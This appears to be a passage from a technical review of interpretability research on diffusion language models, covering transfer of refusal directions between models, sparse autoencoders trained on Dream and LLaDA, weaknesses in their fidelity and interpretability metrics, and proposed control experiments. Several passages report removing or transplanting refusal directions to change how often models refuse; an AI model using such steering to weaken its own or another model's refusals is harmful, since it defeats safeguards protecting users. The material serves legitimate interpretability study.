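As Shnaidman and colleagues say, the null result rules out a universal refusal axis with the same raw coordinates in every model. But there was little reason to expect one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, assume that a direction from one model can't be used directly in another, and their models are all autoregressive. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, cite the LLaDA experiment as an example of copying a direction without first aligning the two activation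 spaces.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Three further experiments could distinguish a difference in coordinates from a difference in how diffusion models represent refusal.

| Experiment | Expected result if only the coordinates differ | Expected result if diffusion changes the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a direction between two unrelated autoregressive models | no effect | some effect, or the LLaDA result says nothing about diffusion |
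| Move LLaDA's direction to Llama-3 through a fitted linear map | about as strong as between two autoregressive models | clearly weaker than between two autoregressive models |
| Copy a direction from a source model to its converted model | works | fails, although it survives similar further training without diffusion |

The first would take very little work. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also have activations of equal width, so an experimenter could run the same test on their chat versions. If the copied direction had no effect there either, diffusion would not be needed to explain the null result.

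For the second, the experimenter runs the same texts through models A and B and fits a map $h_B \approx M h_A + c$. A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant $c$ cancels and the direction becomes $Mv$. A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, $h_A \approx N h_B + e$, because

$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (N h_B + e) = (N^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot e.$$

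The probe's direction in model B is therefore $N^{\top}w$. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, fitting the maps on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Steering vectors mapped from LLaDA to Llama-3 might therefore be weak for reasons unrelated to diffusion, so the experiment needs two autoregressive models as a baseline.

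Bosco and Srinivasan transferred refusal directions across a larger architectural gap than the one between LLaDA and Llama-3. Their main target, Falcon-Mamba, is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information through the text in a running state. They restricted the map between the models' activations to a rotation, which preserves distances and angles. A harm probe from Llama-3.1 still worked on Falcon-Mamba. Removing the rotated refusal direction reduced refusals about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, and far more than removing a random direction. When they left the hardest category of requests out of the fitting, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe.

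The claim that a rotation has no freedom to create the target's refusal direction is too strong. For any two directions, some rotation maps one onto the other. This rotation was fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit could line up the two refusal directions just because that contrast stands out in the data. When the rotation was instead fitted on activations from mismatched prompts as a control, the probe's AUC fell to 0.33. But if the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it also destroyed the contrast, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation.

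A map fitted without data on the concept avoids this problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts, tests it on others, and concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also finds that rotated steering vectors keep much of their effect in another language model. Together with the Falcon-Mamba result, these findings make it more likely that different coordinates explain the null result in Llama-3. For LLaDA, an experimenter could fit the map on neutral, unmasked text and then apply it to the refusal direction.

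### Qwen2.5 and Dream

The third experiment needs no map between the two models' activation spaces, because a converted model starts with its source model's coordinates. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusal directions in Qwen2.5 and Dream. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu et al., 2026) found substantial overlap between the safety-related neurons of Qwen2.5 and those of the diffusion models converted from it.

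Post-training weight changes can also help when moved between autoregressive and diffusion models. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) adds the changes from Qwen2.5's post-training to Dream, which then solves 40.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Without the changes to the MLP blocks, it solves 30.4%. Adding Dream's post-training changes to base Qwen2.5 raises its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 40.5% to 46.7%, but lowers its GSM8K score from 62.5% to 56.0%. The gains are hard to explain unless the two models still share many directions. Refusal directions may be among them, since models usually learn to refuse in the same post-training.

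If a refusal direction failed to transfer from Qwen2.5 to Dream, diffusion would not necessarily be the cause, because post-training can also change the direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained versions, which all have the same architecture and objective. The truthfulness direction stayed nearly the same, but the refusal direction changed a great deal. Adding the official chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Adding the direction from a separately fine-tuned version of the same base model made it refuse 98.

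The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three post-training methods. In each case, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. Even the two most similar methods produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B.

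Dream's instruction tuning came after its conversion, so the chat versions of Dream and Qwen2.5 also differ in their post-training. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the conversion by fine-tuning base Qwen2.5 on Dream's instruction data, provided that it contains enough refusals, and then testing each model's refusal direction in the other. DiffusionGemma and the post-trained Gemma 4 are a more convenient pair, because the source model could already refuse before the conversion. Gemma 4's concept vectors mostly still work in DiffusionGemma, but *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports no test of refusal. If a refusal direction failed to carry over, the result would be harder to interpret than a success, because DiffusionGemma's later reinforcement learning could also have caused the failure.

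## Training sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

A researcher can compute a refusal direction from a modest set of prompts, but training a sparse autoencoder takes many millions of activations, so the choice of activations matters a great deal. In Dream or LLaDA, unlike in an autoregressive model, a position's activation changes with the pattern of masks, and the position itself is masked about half of the time.

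Wang and colleagues responded by training separate dictionaries for masked and visible positions. Their results and the dictionaries trained by Zhou and colleagues are reasonable evidence that sparse autoencoders carry over to diffusion models, both those converted from autoregressive models and those trained from scratch. But one of the measures used is too easy to score well on. The most surprising finding, that inserting a dictionary can lower a diffusion model's loss, is also poor evidence that the dictionary is good.

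### From damaged text to a dictionary

Wang and colleagues mask a text as in diffusion training, with a uniformly drawn mask rate $t$, run the model once on the result and record the residual stream at one layer. Then they keep the activations from a set of positions $S$, which contains either all the masked positions or all the visible ones, and train an autoencoder to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_i \rVert_1\right)\right],$$

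where $h_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $\hat{h}_i$ its reconstruction and $f_i$ the list of feature strengths. From the input "The lake □ □ this year", the masked-position dictionary gets two activations and the visible-position dictionary gets four.

The penalty on $f_i$ is odd, because these are Top-K autoencoders. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that a Top-K limit normally replaces that penalty. If the training used both, the penalty would have shrunk the features that the limit keeps, making the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

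The factor $1/|S|$ gives every text the same weight. However, the paper's appendix describes putting all positions into one long list, which would give more weight to texts with more positions of the kind the dictionary is trained on. The number of masked positions in a text is proportional to its mask rate $t$, so the mask rate behind a randomly chosen masked activation would have density $2t$. Its average would be 2/3, and three quarters of the masked activations would come from texts that are more than half masked. For the visible-position dictionary, the average mask rate would be 1/3. The two dictionaries would then differ in how heavily masked their training texts were, as well as in the kind of position.

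In LLaDA, the split separates the positions where the model predicts a missing word from those that only supply context. In Dream it doesn't, because Dream predicts each blank from the position to its left. That neighbour is visible with probability $1-t$, so over uniformly drawn mask rates the share of blanks that Dream predicts from a visible position is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t\,dt} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

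The masked-position dictionary for Dream therefore misses the states that produce a third of the predictions counted in the loss. Wang and colleagues define masked positions the same way for both models. Moving the selection one position to the left for Dream would be a small change and would make the two models' dictionaries easier to compare.

Randomly masking corpus text also only approximates the conditions during generation, when the model has generated the visible words itself and the sampler usually fills the most confident positions first. A dictionary that does well on partly masked documents could therefore do worse on partly generated answers.

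### The four models, and the choices of Zhou and colleagues

Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and Qwen2.5-7B at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, and on LLaDA and LLaMA-3-8B at layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 26 and 30. At each layer they used six sparsity levels ($L_0$, the number of features active at once), which makes 36 autoencoders per model. Every autoencoder has about 16,000 features and was trained with a budget of 150 million tokens from The Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, and a context of 2,048 tokens.

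The equal budget of 150 million tokens may slightly favour the autoregressive models. If it includes the positions discarded for each diffusion dictionary, that dictionary was trained on only about 75 million activations.

Zhou and colleagues used a simpler setup, training one dictionary per layer without separating masked from visible positions. They sampled mask rates uniformly, used text from OpenWebText and kept 32 features active in every model. An extra loss term trained features that had stopped activating to fit the remaining reconstruction error.

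When one dictionary is trained on all mask rates, a feature may be more useful at some rates than at others. Zhou and colleagues tested this on their small model, MDLM. They sorted activations into five bands, from nearly clean to nearly fully masked text. In each band they measured how well a feature separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the class averages divided by the standard deviation. They then measured how much the size of $d$ varies across the bands, as a percentage of its average.

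Their table doesn't support their claim that this analysis shows feature activations varying by less than 15%. The median variation is between 14% and 22%, depending on the layer and attribute, and only 20 to 60% of the top features stay below 15%. The analysis also measures how well features separate classes, not how strongly they activate. One sentiment feature has a $d$ of 0.007 in nearly clean text and 0.170 in nearly fully masked text, while more than 70% of the topic features get weaker as masking increases. A dictionary trained on all mask rates can evidently work, but some of its features are useful only at some mask rates.

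### Fidelity by layer and sparsity

Wang and colleagues judge their dictionaries by two measures. The first, which they call explained variance, compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the squared length of the activation:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert_2^2}.$$

For the second, they replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the later layers carry on from there, and record the change in loss:

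$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with reconstruction}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}.$$

For the diffusion models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the $1/t$-weighted denoising loss on held-out text. A perfect reconstruction would give an explained variance of 1 and a loss change of 0.

They plot both measures as curves without tabulating them, so the trends are clearer than the exact values. In LLaDA, explained variance rises steadily as more features are active. Early and middle layers reach high values at moderate sparsity, while deep layers need more active features to reach the same values. The loss change also moves towards zero as $L_0$ grows, and dictionaries that are too sparse worsen the loss most in deep layers. Dream follows the same pattern, which is useful evidence for method transfer because Dream started from an autoregressive model and LLaDA did not.

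The definition doesn't make clear which positions are replaced. "The residual stream at the target layer" could mean every position or only the kind used in training. If a dictionary trained on masked positions also replaces activations at the visible words, it has to reconstruct activations unlike any in its training data, and those activations carry the text. If it replaces only the masked positions in layer 1, which have had little chance to gather information from their surroundings, a small change in loss is weak evidence that the dictionary is good.

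### How to score 0.9 with no active features

Explained variance usually measures spread around the average. The formula above measures distance from zero instead, so a dictionary gets credit for reproducing the average. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the denominator splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mu \rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose the mean $\mu$ accounts for 90% of the squared length. An autoencoder with all 16,000 features switched off and its decoder offset $b_D$ set to $\mu$ would output $\mu$ for every token. Its error would be 10% of the total, so it would score 0.9 while explaining none of the differences between tokens.

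If $m$ is the share of the squared length that belongs to the mean, the usual centred score follows from the published one:

$$\mathrm{EV}_{\text{centred}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{EV}}{1 - m}.$$

A published score of 0.95 corresponds to a centred score of 0.95 if $m$ is 0, 0.90 if $m$ is 0.5, and 0.50 if $m$ is 0.9.

This makes comparisons between layers and models hard to interpret, because $m$ can differ between them. Every blank enters the first layer as the same vector, so the mean probably accounts for a large share of the squared length at masked positions in early layers. High scores there may therefore be easy to reach, and scores may appear to decline with depth partly because $m$ declines. Publishing $m$ for each layer would settle this and requires no new training.

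A few very long activations can distort the score too, and centring barely helps. If one token in a thousand has an activation of length 10,000 and all the others have length 100, the rare token supplies about 91% of the average squared length. A dictionary that reconstructs that token perfectly and outputs zero for all the others would then score 0.91. Such a case is plausible because Qwen2.5-7B has very large activation values. Calculating a score for each token and reporting the median would avoid the problem.

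The change in loss is the better measure, because later layers need more than the average activation to predict the right word. Wang and colleagues observe that two dictionaries can differ in explained variance at layer 1 and still affect the loss almost equally.

### Why a worse copy might lower the loss

Inserting a sparse dictionary into the early layers of Dream or LLaDA can make $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ negative, which means that, by this measure, the diffusion model predicts the hidden words better from the reconstruction than from its own activations. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as "absent or markedly weaker" in autoregressive models. They don't explain it, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version repeats the finding without adding an explanation.

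The loss falls most when few features are active, which is also when the reconstruction is worst, and the effect fades as $L_0$ grows. The improvement must come from something the dictionary drops or distorts, so a fall in the loss is a departure from fidelity, just as a rise is. Wang and colleagues seem wrong to count it as part of a favourable trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

One possible cause is overconfidence. Suppose a model has to choose between two words, gives its favourite a probability of 0.99, and is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is

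$$-0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 \approx 0.93.$$

If a blurred activation lowers the 0.99 to 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.54, even though the model makes the same choices. An experimenter could test this by softening the original model's probabilities with a single temperature, chosen on separate text, and repeating the comparison. If the dictionary no longer lowers the loss, overconfidence was the cause. Rulli and colleagues' experiments on LLaDA count somewhat against this explanation, because later layers mostly restored the original signal after a change in an early layer.

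The weighting of the loss could also contribute. Dream's training replaced the factor $1/t$ with a weight based on the distance to visible text, so the evaluation uses a different loss from training, and a distortion could improve one while hurting the other. Low mask rates deserve particular attention because each blank then has a large weight. Zhou and colleagues used a logit lens to compare Dream's predictions with its final text over 64 denoising steps. At visible positions, the match peaked at 97.6% halfway through and fell to 66.4% by the last step. They suspect that nearly complete text is unusual input for Dream. This evidence is indirect, since visible words don't enter the loss, and weighting can't fully explain the effect because LLaDA did train with $1/t$ and shows it too. Plotting the unweighted loss change separately for each mask rate would show which rates produce the improvement.

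Large weights also make the measurement noisy. In a text of 2,048 tokens with a mask rate of 0.001, about two tokens are masked, each with a weight of 1,000. If the dictionary happens to raise the log-probability of one correct token by 0.5, the text's loss falls by 500, or 0.24 per token. By contrast, an improvement of 0.01 on every masked token in a half-masked text lowers the loss by only about 0.01 per token. Two models show the same pattern, which is evidence against pure chance, but weaker evidence if the evaluation reused one small set of masked texts for every dictionary. Confidence intervals over many maskings, with the same masks before and after inserting the dictionary, would show whether the pattern is larger than the noise.

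Another possibility is that early layers carry detail that makes the diffusion model's predictions worse. The similarity between neighbouring layers in LLaDA and its tolerance for skipped layers fit this idea. But Dream has no such run of similar layers and still shows the effect, and tolerating the loss of a layer's contribution doesn't mean the model benefits from it. A useful control would be a cruder filter, such as replacing each activation with the mean or keeping only its largest principal components, with the reconstruction error matched to the dictionary's. If these filters also lower the loss, the improvement doesn't depend on the learned features.

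Less training may also leave more mistakes for a crude filter to correct. Comparing LLaDA with its successor iLLaDA could help test this, since they are the same size but iLLaDA was trained on about five times as many tokens. If the effect is much weaker in iLLaDA, the amount of training would be a better explanation than diffusion, although the two models differ in other ways too.

Overconfidence seems the most plausible of these, mainly because it can explain why a model scores better after losing information. It could also explain why the effect is limited to early layers, if sparse reconstructions in deep layers lose so much information that the damage outweighs any gain from lower confidence.

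Whatever the cause, a measure that can't go below zero would be safer. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before insertion, $p$, and after it, $\hat{p}$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)}.$$

*Crosscoding Through Time* mentions the divergence as an alternative training objective for sparse autoencoders, and it works equally well as a test. In the two-word example, the loss improves by 0.38, while the divergence of 0.07 correctly shows a change. Averaging the divergence over blanks would also prevent gains at some mask rates from hiding losses at others.

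### Scoring the explanations

Even a faithful dictionary is of little use if people can't interpret its features. Wang and colleagues tested how well the features of dictionaries trained on Dream can be explained, using an automated procedure with 5 million tokens of held-out text and up to 1,000 features per dictionary. For each feature, GPT-4o mini reads the passages where the feature is strongest, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict which passages in an unmarked set activate the feature. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly.

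The paper gives full results for four features. Each was tested on 14 passages, four of which activated it. The last column shows balanced accuracy, calculated from the published predictions by averaging the accuracy on active and on inactive passages.

| Explanation of the feature | Published score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "ht" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The Internet of Things | 0.929 | 0.875 |
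| Single-letter variables in formulas | 0.714 | 0.725 |
| The letter "e" | 0.286 | 0.500 |

A judge that always answered "none" would get 10 of the 14 right and score 0.714, the same as the explanation about variables. Plain accuracy can therefore make a useless explanation look fairly good. On balanced accuracy, always answering "none" scores 0.5, so the explanation about variables has some value. The low score for "e" may reflect a problem with the explanation rather than the feature. Nearly every English passage contains an "e", so the judge predicted that all 14 would activate the feature.

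Wang and colleagues don't report an average score for Dream or a comparison with Qwen2.5. Their examples show that a diffusion model's dictionary contains clear features, but not how common those features are or whether an autoregressive dictionary has more of them.

The description of the procedure doesn't mention masking either. If the judge's passages came from runs on complete text, then even the explanations for a dictionary trained on masked positions were based on visible words. At a masked position, a feature for "ht" would have to mean that the model predicts a word with those letters. One could test this by masking words that contain "ht" and measuring whether the feature still activates at those positions.

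In the lay summary of the ICML version, Wang and colleagues describe features related to "topics, languages, or styles", but of the four published examples, only the Internet of Things is clearly a topic. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence for features of this kind. They selected features that separate sports from business news or positive from negative reviews, then multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes. In layer 23 of Dream, two of the strongest sports features promote words such as "team", "players" and "game". The sentiment features are less clear. One LLaDA feature for positive reviews promotes "recommended" and "deserves", but another promotes "aras", "bec" and "apical". Zhou and colleagues call the selected features semantically coherent, which is too strong a description for some of them. However, this check has the same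 weakness as the logit lens, so a feature with strange top tokens may still have a clear meaning.

### Features during a denoising run

Wang and colleagues also applied the dictionaries to Dream while it answered 800 GSM8K questions, filling one blank per step for 128 steps. At most positions, the strongest feature stayed the same from one step to the next, both before and after the position was filled. This is some evidence that one dictionary can be used throughout a run, but it would be stronger if the analysis excluded any features that are strong on nearly every token, because those would remain strongest whatever the text was about.

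The wider set of strong features changed more, and how much depended on the order in which Dream filled the blanks. With a random order, the features changed little and Dream answered 8% of the questions correctly. With two orders that first fill the positions where the model is most confident, accuracy was 56% and 59%. In those runs, the features at blanks shifted early and then settled, while deep-layer features kept changing after a word was filled in. Autoregressive models have no equivalent of that later change, because their activations at a word are fixed once it is written.

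They conjecture that these dynamics are related to accuracy and could help design better orders. Three orders are too few to establish that, especially since two are nearly the same, and the random order produced much worse text, which could itself change the features. A better test would keep the order fixed and check whether Dream is right more often on questions where its features shift more in the early steps.

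## Reusing a feature dictionary

Training one dictionary on Qwen2.5 and another on Dream tests whether the method works on both models. Inserting Qwen2.5's dictionary into Dream would test whether Dream still uses Qwen2.5's directions, but nobody seems to have published that test. Wang and colleagues could have run it by swapping their dictionaries for the two models, but they did not. Those dictionaries cover the same layers, are the same size and were trained on the same corpus, and both models' activations have 3,584 dimensions, so either dictionary would fit into the other model unchanged.

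There also seems to be no published test of a Gemma 4 dictionary on DiffusionGemma, and no crosscoder (a dictionary trained jointly on two models) for any converted model and its source. One reason may be a shortage of ready-made dictionaries. The second release of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* covers Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so neither covers the source model of DiffusionGemma or Dream.

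### From base Dream to instruction-tuned Dream

The closest published test uses only Dream models. Wang and colleagues trained one masked-position dictionary on base Dream and another, with identical settings, on the instruction-tuned version. They inserted each into the instruction-tuned model at a range of sparsity levels. Through layer 23, the dictionary from base Dream did about as well as the one trained on the instruction-tuned model, on both explained variance and loss change. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the two dictionaries affected the loss differently.

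The gap was larger when the instruction-tuned model wrote its own answers, generating 30 tokens in 30 denoising steps. The borrowed dictionary still worked in the shallow and middle layers, but at layer 27 it raised the loss much more than the purpose-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that base Dream's deepest layer lacks directions that matter for following instructions. A shift in the average activation could also have this effect. Layer 27 is at or next to the end of a 28-layer network, so there is little computation left to correct a reconstruction error. That may explain why the difference showed up only there, though not why one dictionary did worse than the other at the same layer.

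In the reverse test, they inserted the instruction-tuned model's dictionary into base Dream, and the loss changes were again very similar. Explained variance differed more clearly at layer 1, without a matching difference in loss.

In the abstract of the ICML version, Wang and colleagues conclude that features "remain stable during DLM post-training". Their experiments support a weaker claim, because they measured how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, not which features it uses. A dictionary could reconstruct the tuned model's activations well with a different set of active features, and its labels would then be misleading. They also didn't test an unrelated dictionary for comparison, so it's hard to know how low a bad score would be, especially since a dictionary can raise its score on their version of explained variance by reproducing the average activation.

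Instruction tuning is also a small change compared with conversion, because it used far less data and did not alter the attention pattern or the masks. Success through layer 23 is therefore weak evidence about Qwen2.5's dictionary. The failure at layer 27 is more informative, since conversion is unlikely to do less damage there than instruction tuning did.

Reusing a dictionary doesn't always work between autoregressive models either. The forum post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that the result depends on the model and the fine-tuning. For Gemma-2b, some features seemed to transfer even though the dictionary as a whole did poorly on the fine-tuned model. A test on Dream should therefore look at individual features as well as averages.

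### Comparing features across diffusion models

Zhou and colleagues compared features from separately trained dictionaries. For each model they took the 50 features that best separate two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. They then found each feature's closest match among the other model's 50 and averaged the similarities.

MDLM and SEDD both have 768-dimensional activations, so they could take the cosine between decoder directions directly. Dream and LLaDA are wider than MDLM, and a cosine between vectors of different lengths is undefined. For these pairs, they multiplied each decoder direction $d_j$ by its own model's unembedding matrix, which gives one number per token:

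$$v_j = \frac{W_U\, d_j}{\lVert W_U\, d_j \rVert}.$$

They kept only the tokens that both vocabularies contain and took the cosine between the resulting vectors.

| Pair | Training loss | Basis of comparison | Mean best match | Highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM / SEDD | different | 768 activation coordinates | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| MDLM / Dream | same family | 42,284 shared tokens | 0.23 | 0.54 |
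| MDLM / LLaDA | same family | 42,450 shared tokens | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters most in how models arrange their features. The numbers don't support this, because 0.08 is on a different scale from 0.23 and 0.15.

Chance would produce the 0.08. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The largest of 50 such cosines averages about 2.25 times that, or 0.081, and the largest of all 2,500 pairs about 3.5 times, or 0.127. Picking the best match therefore accounts for all of the excess over 0.036, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to structure the models learned from the same data.

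A chance-level score also doesn't show that the different losses are responsible. The shared GPT-2 architecture, which is why Zhou and colleagues consider the direct comparison valid, gives both models the same number of coordinates but doesn't make each coordinate mean the same thing in both. So two copies of MDLM trained from different random seeds might also score 0.08.

The comparison through the vocabulary has a different chance level, which they didn't measure. The average cosine over all 2,500 pairs is about zero, as they point out, but the best match depends on the spread of the cosines. If cosines between unrelated features had a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 50 would average about 0.22. A spread of that size is plausible because the unembedding matrix stretches some directions far more than others, which pushes the projected vectors towards one another or apart.

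The matches also aren't as clean as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The average similarity is 0.29 when Dream's features are matched to MDLM's, but only 0.18 when MDLM's are matched to Dream's. They attribute this difference to each Dream feature having a single clean counterpart in MDLM. But with 50 features on each side, one-to-one matches would give the same average in both directions, so it's more likely that many Dream features share the same few matches.

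Three controls would help: comparing MDLM with SEDD by the vocabulary method, two MDLM seeds by both methods, and MDLM with Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5's features matched MDLM's as well as Dream's do, the diffusion objective would not explain the match between Dream and MDLM. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a dictionary can be reused, because the vocabulary method pairs features that promote similar words, regardless of their directions.

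### Crosscoders and shared dictionaries

A crosscoder gives two models one common list of feature strengths, but separate directions:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_E^A h_A + W_E^B h_B + b_E\right), \qquad \hat{h}_A = W_D^A f + b_A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = W_D^B f + b_B.$$

A crosscoder can work on models with unrelated coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, trained on 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance for a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one.

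In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary for four autoregressive models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on each model alone. They can also add a new model by training only its encoder, decoder and offsets, keeping the list of features and their descriptions fixed.

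This would be a sensible fallback if Qwen2.5's dictionary failed on Dream, since the laborious work of labelling features would not have to be repeated. But it isn't direct transfer, because the new model gets its own directions.

A crosscoder trained on a converted model and its source could measure how far each feature has turned since conversion began. The two models share the same coordinates at the start of conversion, so $\cos(d_j^A, d_j^B)$ would measure the turn between feature $j$'s two columns, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. Features that only the converted model uses might show what diffusion training added. How often the two models use the same features would be weaker evidence, because choosing features jointly forces some of that agreement, as Ognev and colleagues warn.

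### How a shifted average activates the wrong features

A dictionary can fail on a converted model even if every direction is intact. A Top-K encoder gives feature $j$ the score

$$a_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W_E$, and keeps the $K$ largest positive scores. Suppose conversion adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. The score becomes $a_j + w_j \cdot \delta$. The extra term is the same for every token, so some features gain an advantage on all texts, whatever the texts are about.

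Take a formal letter in French and a dictionary that keeps two features:

| Feature | Score in source model | Change from the shift | Score in converted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Formal | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooking | 0.5 | +5 | 5.5 |

The letter activates the "French" and "formal" features in the source model but "cooking" and "formal" in the converted model, although the letter has nothing to do with food.

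A large dictionary is more vulnerable to this than a single probe. If $\delta$ has length 30 and the encoder directions are unit vectors unrelated to it, a score typically changes by $30/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.5$. That hardly matters for one probe with well-separated classes, but among 16,000 features, about 360 gain more than 1.0, and the largest gain is about 2.0. If the dictionary keeps only 80 features, those 360 can displace many weak but correct ones.

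Re-centring tests for this. The experimenter measures the average activation in each model, $\mu_Q$ for Qwen2.5 and $\mu_D$ for Dream, moves Dream's activations to Qwen2.5's average before encoding, and moves the reconstruction back afterwards:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_E(h - \mu_D + \mu_Q) + b_E\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D f + b_D + \mu_D - \mu_Q.$$

Every direction in the dictionary stays as it was, so if the right features come back, the shift was the problem.

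Masked and visible positions need separate averages at each mask rate, as in the correction for probes. A few very large activations can also distort a mean. *D-Scope* (2026), which covers sparse autoencoders for image generators, includes the geometric median as an alternative initial value for the decoder offset. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, and outliers affect it much less than they affect the mean.

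### Testing Qwen2.5's dictionary on Dream

With Wang and colleagues' dictionaries, the missing experiment would need little new training.

1. Choose one layer, such as layer 14, and one sparsity level, such as 80 active features, in the base versions of both models. Dream's own dictionaries provide the ceiling, with the masked-position one for blanks and the visible-position one for words. An unrelated model's dictionary provides the floor. LLaMA-3's won't fit, because its activations have 4,096 dimensions, but Gemma 2 9B has the right width. Its dictionary would need Dream's activations rescaled to the typical length of Gemma's.
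2. Run the same texts through both models. Qwen2.5 gets them complete. Dream gets them complete with causal attention, then complete with full attention, then with 15%, 50% and 85% of the tokens masked.
3. Sort Dream's positions into visible and masked, and split each group by whether the next token is masked, because of Dream's one-position shift.
4. Insert each dictionary at one group of positions at a time. Measure explained variance around the group's average, and the change in denoising loss. Complete text has no blanks and therefore no denoising loss, so there only explained variance applies.
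5. Apply Qwen2.5's encoder to both models' activations at the same token, and compare the two sets of active features. If 60 of 80 are the same, the Jaccard index is $60/100 = 0.6$. Some features are active on nearly every token, so the chance level should come from pairs of different tokens.
6. Repeat everything with re-centring, for the unrelated dictionary too, and then at other layers.

For explained variance, a convenient summary is the share of the possible improvement that the borrowed dictionary achieves:

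$$\frac{\mathrm{EV}_{\text{Qwen2.5}} - \mathrm{EV}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{EV}_{\text{Dream}} - \mathrm{EV}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

With a floor of 0.2, a ceiling of 0.8 and a borrowed score of 0.7, this is 83%.

A better ceiling for feature agreement is the agreement between base Qwen2.5 and its instruction-tuned version when the same dictionary is applied to both. Dream's own dictionary can't provide that ceiling because separately trained dictionaries disagree on most features even when only the random seed differs, according to earlier work that Ognev and colleagues cite.

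Reconstruction and agreement together would distinguish several outcomes:

| Reconstruction | Same features active | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| near the ceiling | mostly | the dictionary and its labels can be reused |
| near the ceiling | rarely | the directions still cover Dream's activations, but the labels are unreliable |
| well below the ceiling | mostly | the old features survive, and Dream has added directions that the dictionary lacks |
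| poor until re-centring | rarely until re-centring | the average activation has shifted |
| poor even after re-centring | rarely even after re-centring | the directions have changed, or the information is missing |

Low agreement at masked positions would not by itself be evidence against the dictionary, because Qwen2.5 receives the actual word there and Dream receives a mask token. The dictionary will probably do worst at these positions in early layers, where the activation still mostly reflects the mask token, which Qwen2.5 never processed. If so, reuse could fail in early layers because the input is unfamiliar and in late layers because drift has accumulated.

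A version of this test with Qwen3 may take even less work. *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries for every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and Peng and colleagues converted a Qwen3 model of that size with and without their alignment loss. Conversion keeps the layers and the width, so the dictionaries would fit. If the conversions started from the same base weights, inserting one dictionary into both converted models would show whether alignment preserves the features themselves or only the average cosine similarity. For DiffusionGemma, someone would first have to train a dictionary on Gemma 4, and could then start by applying it to DiffusionGemma's causal pass over the prompt.
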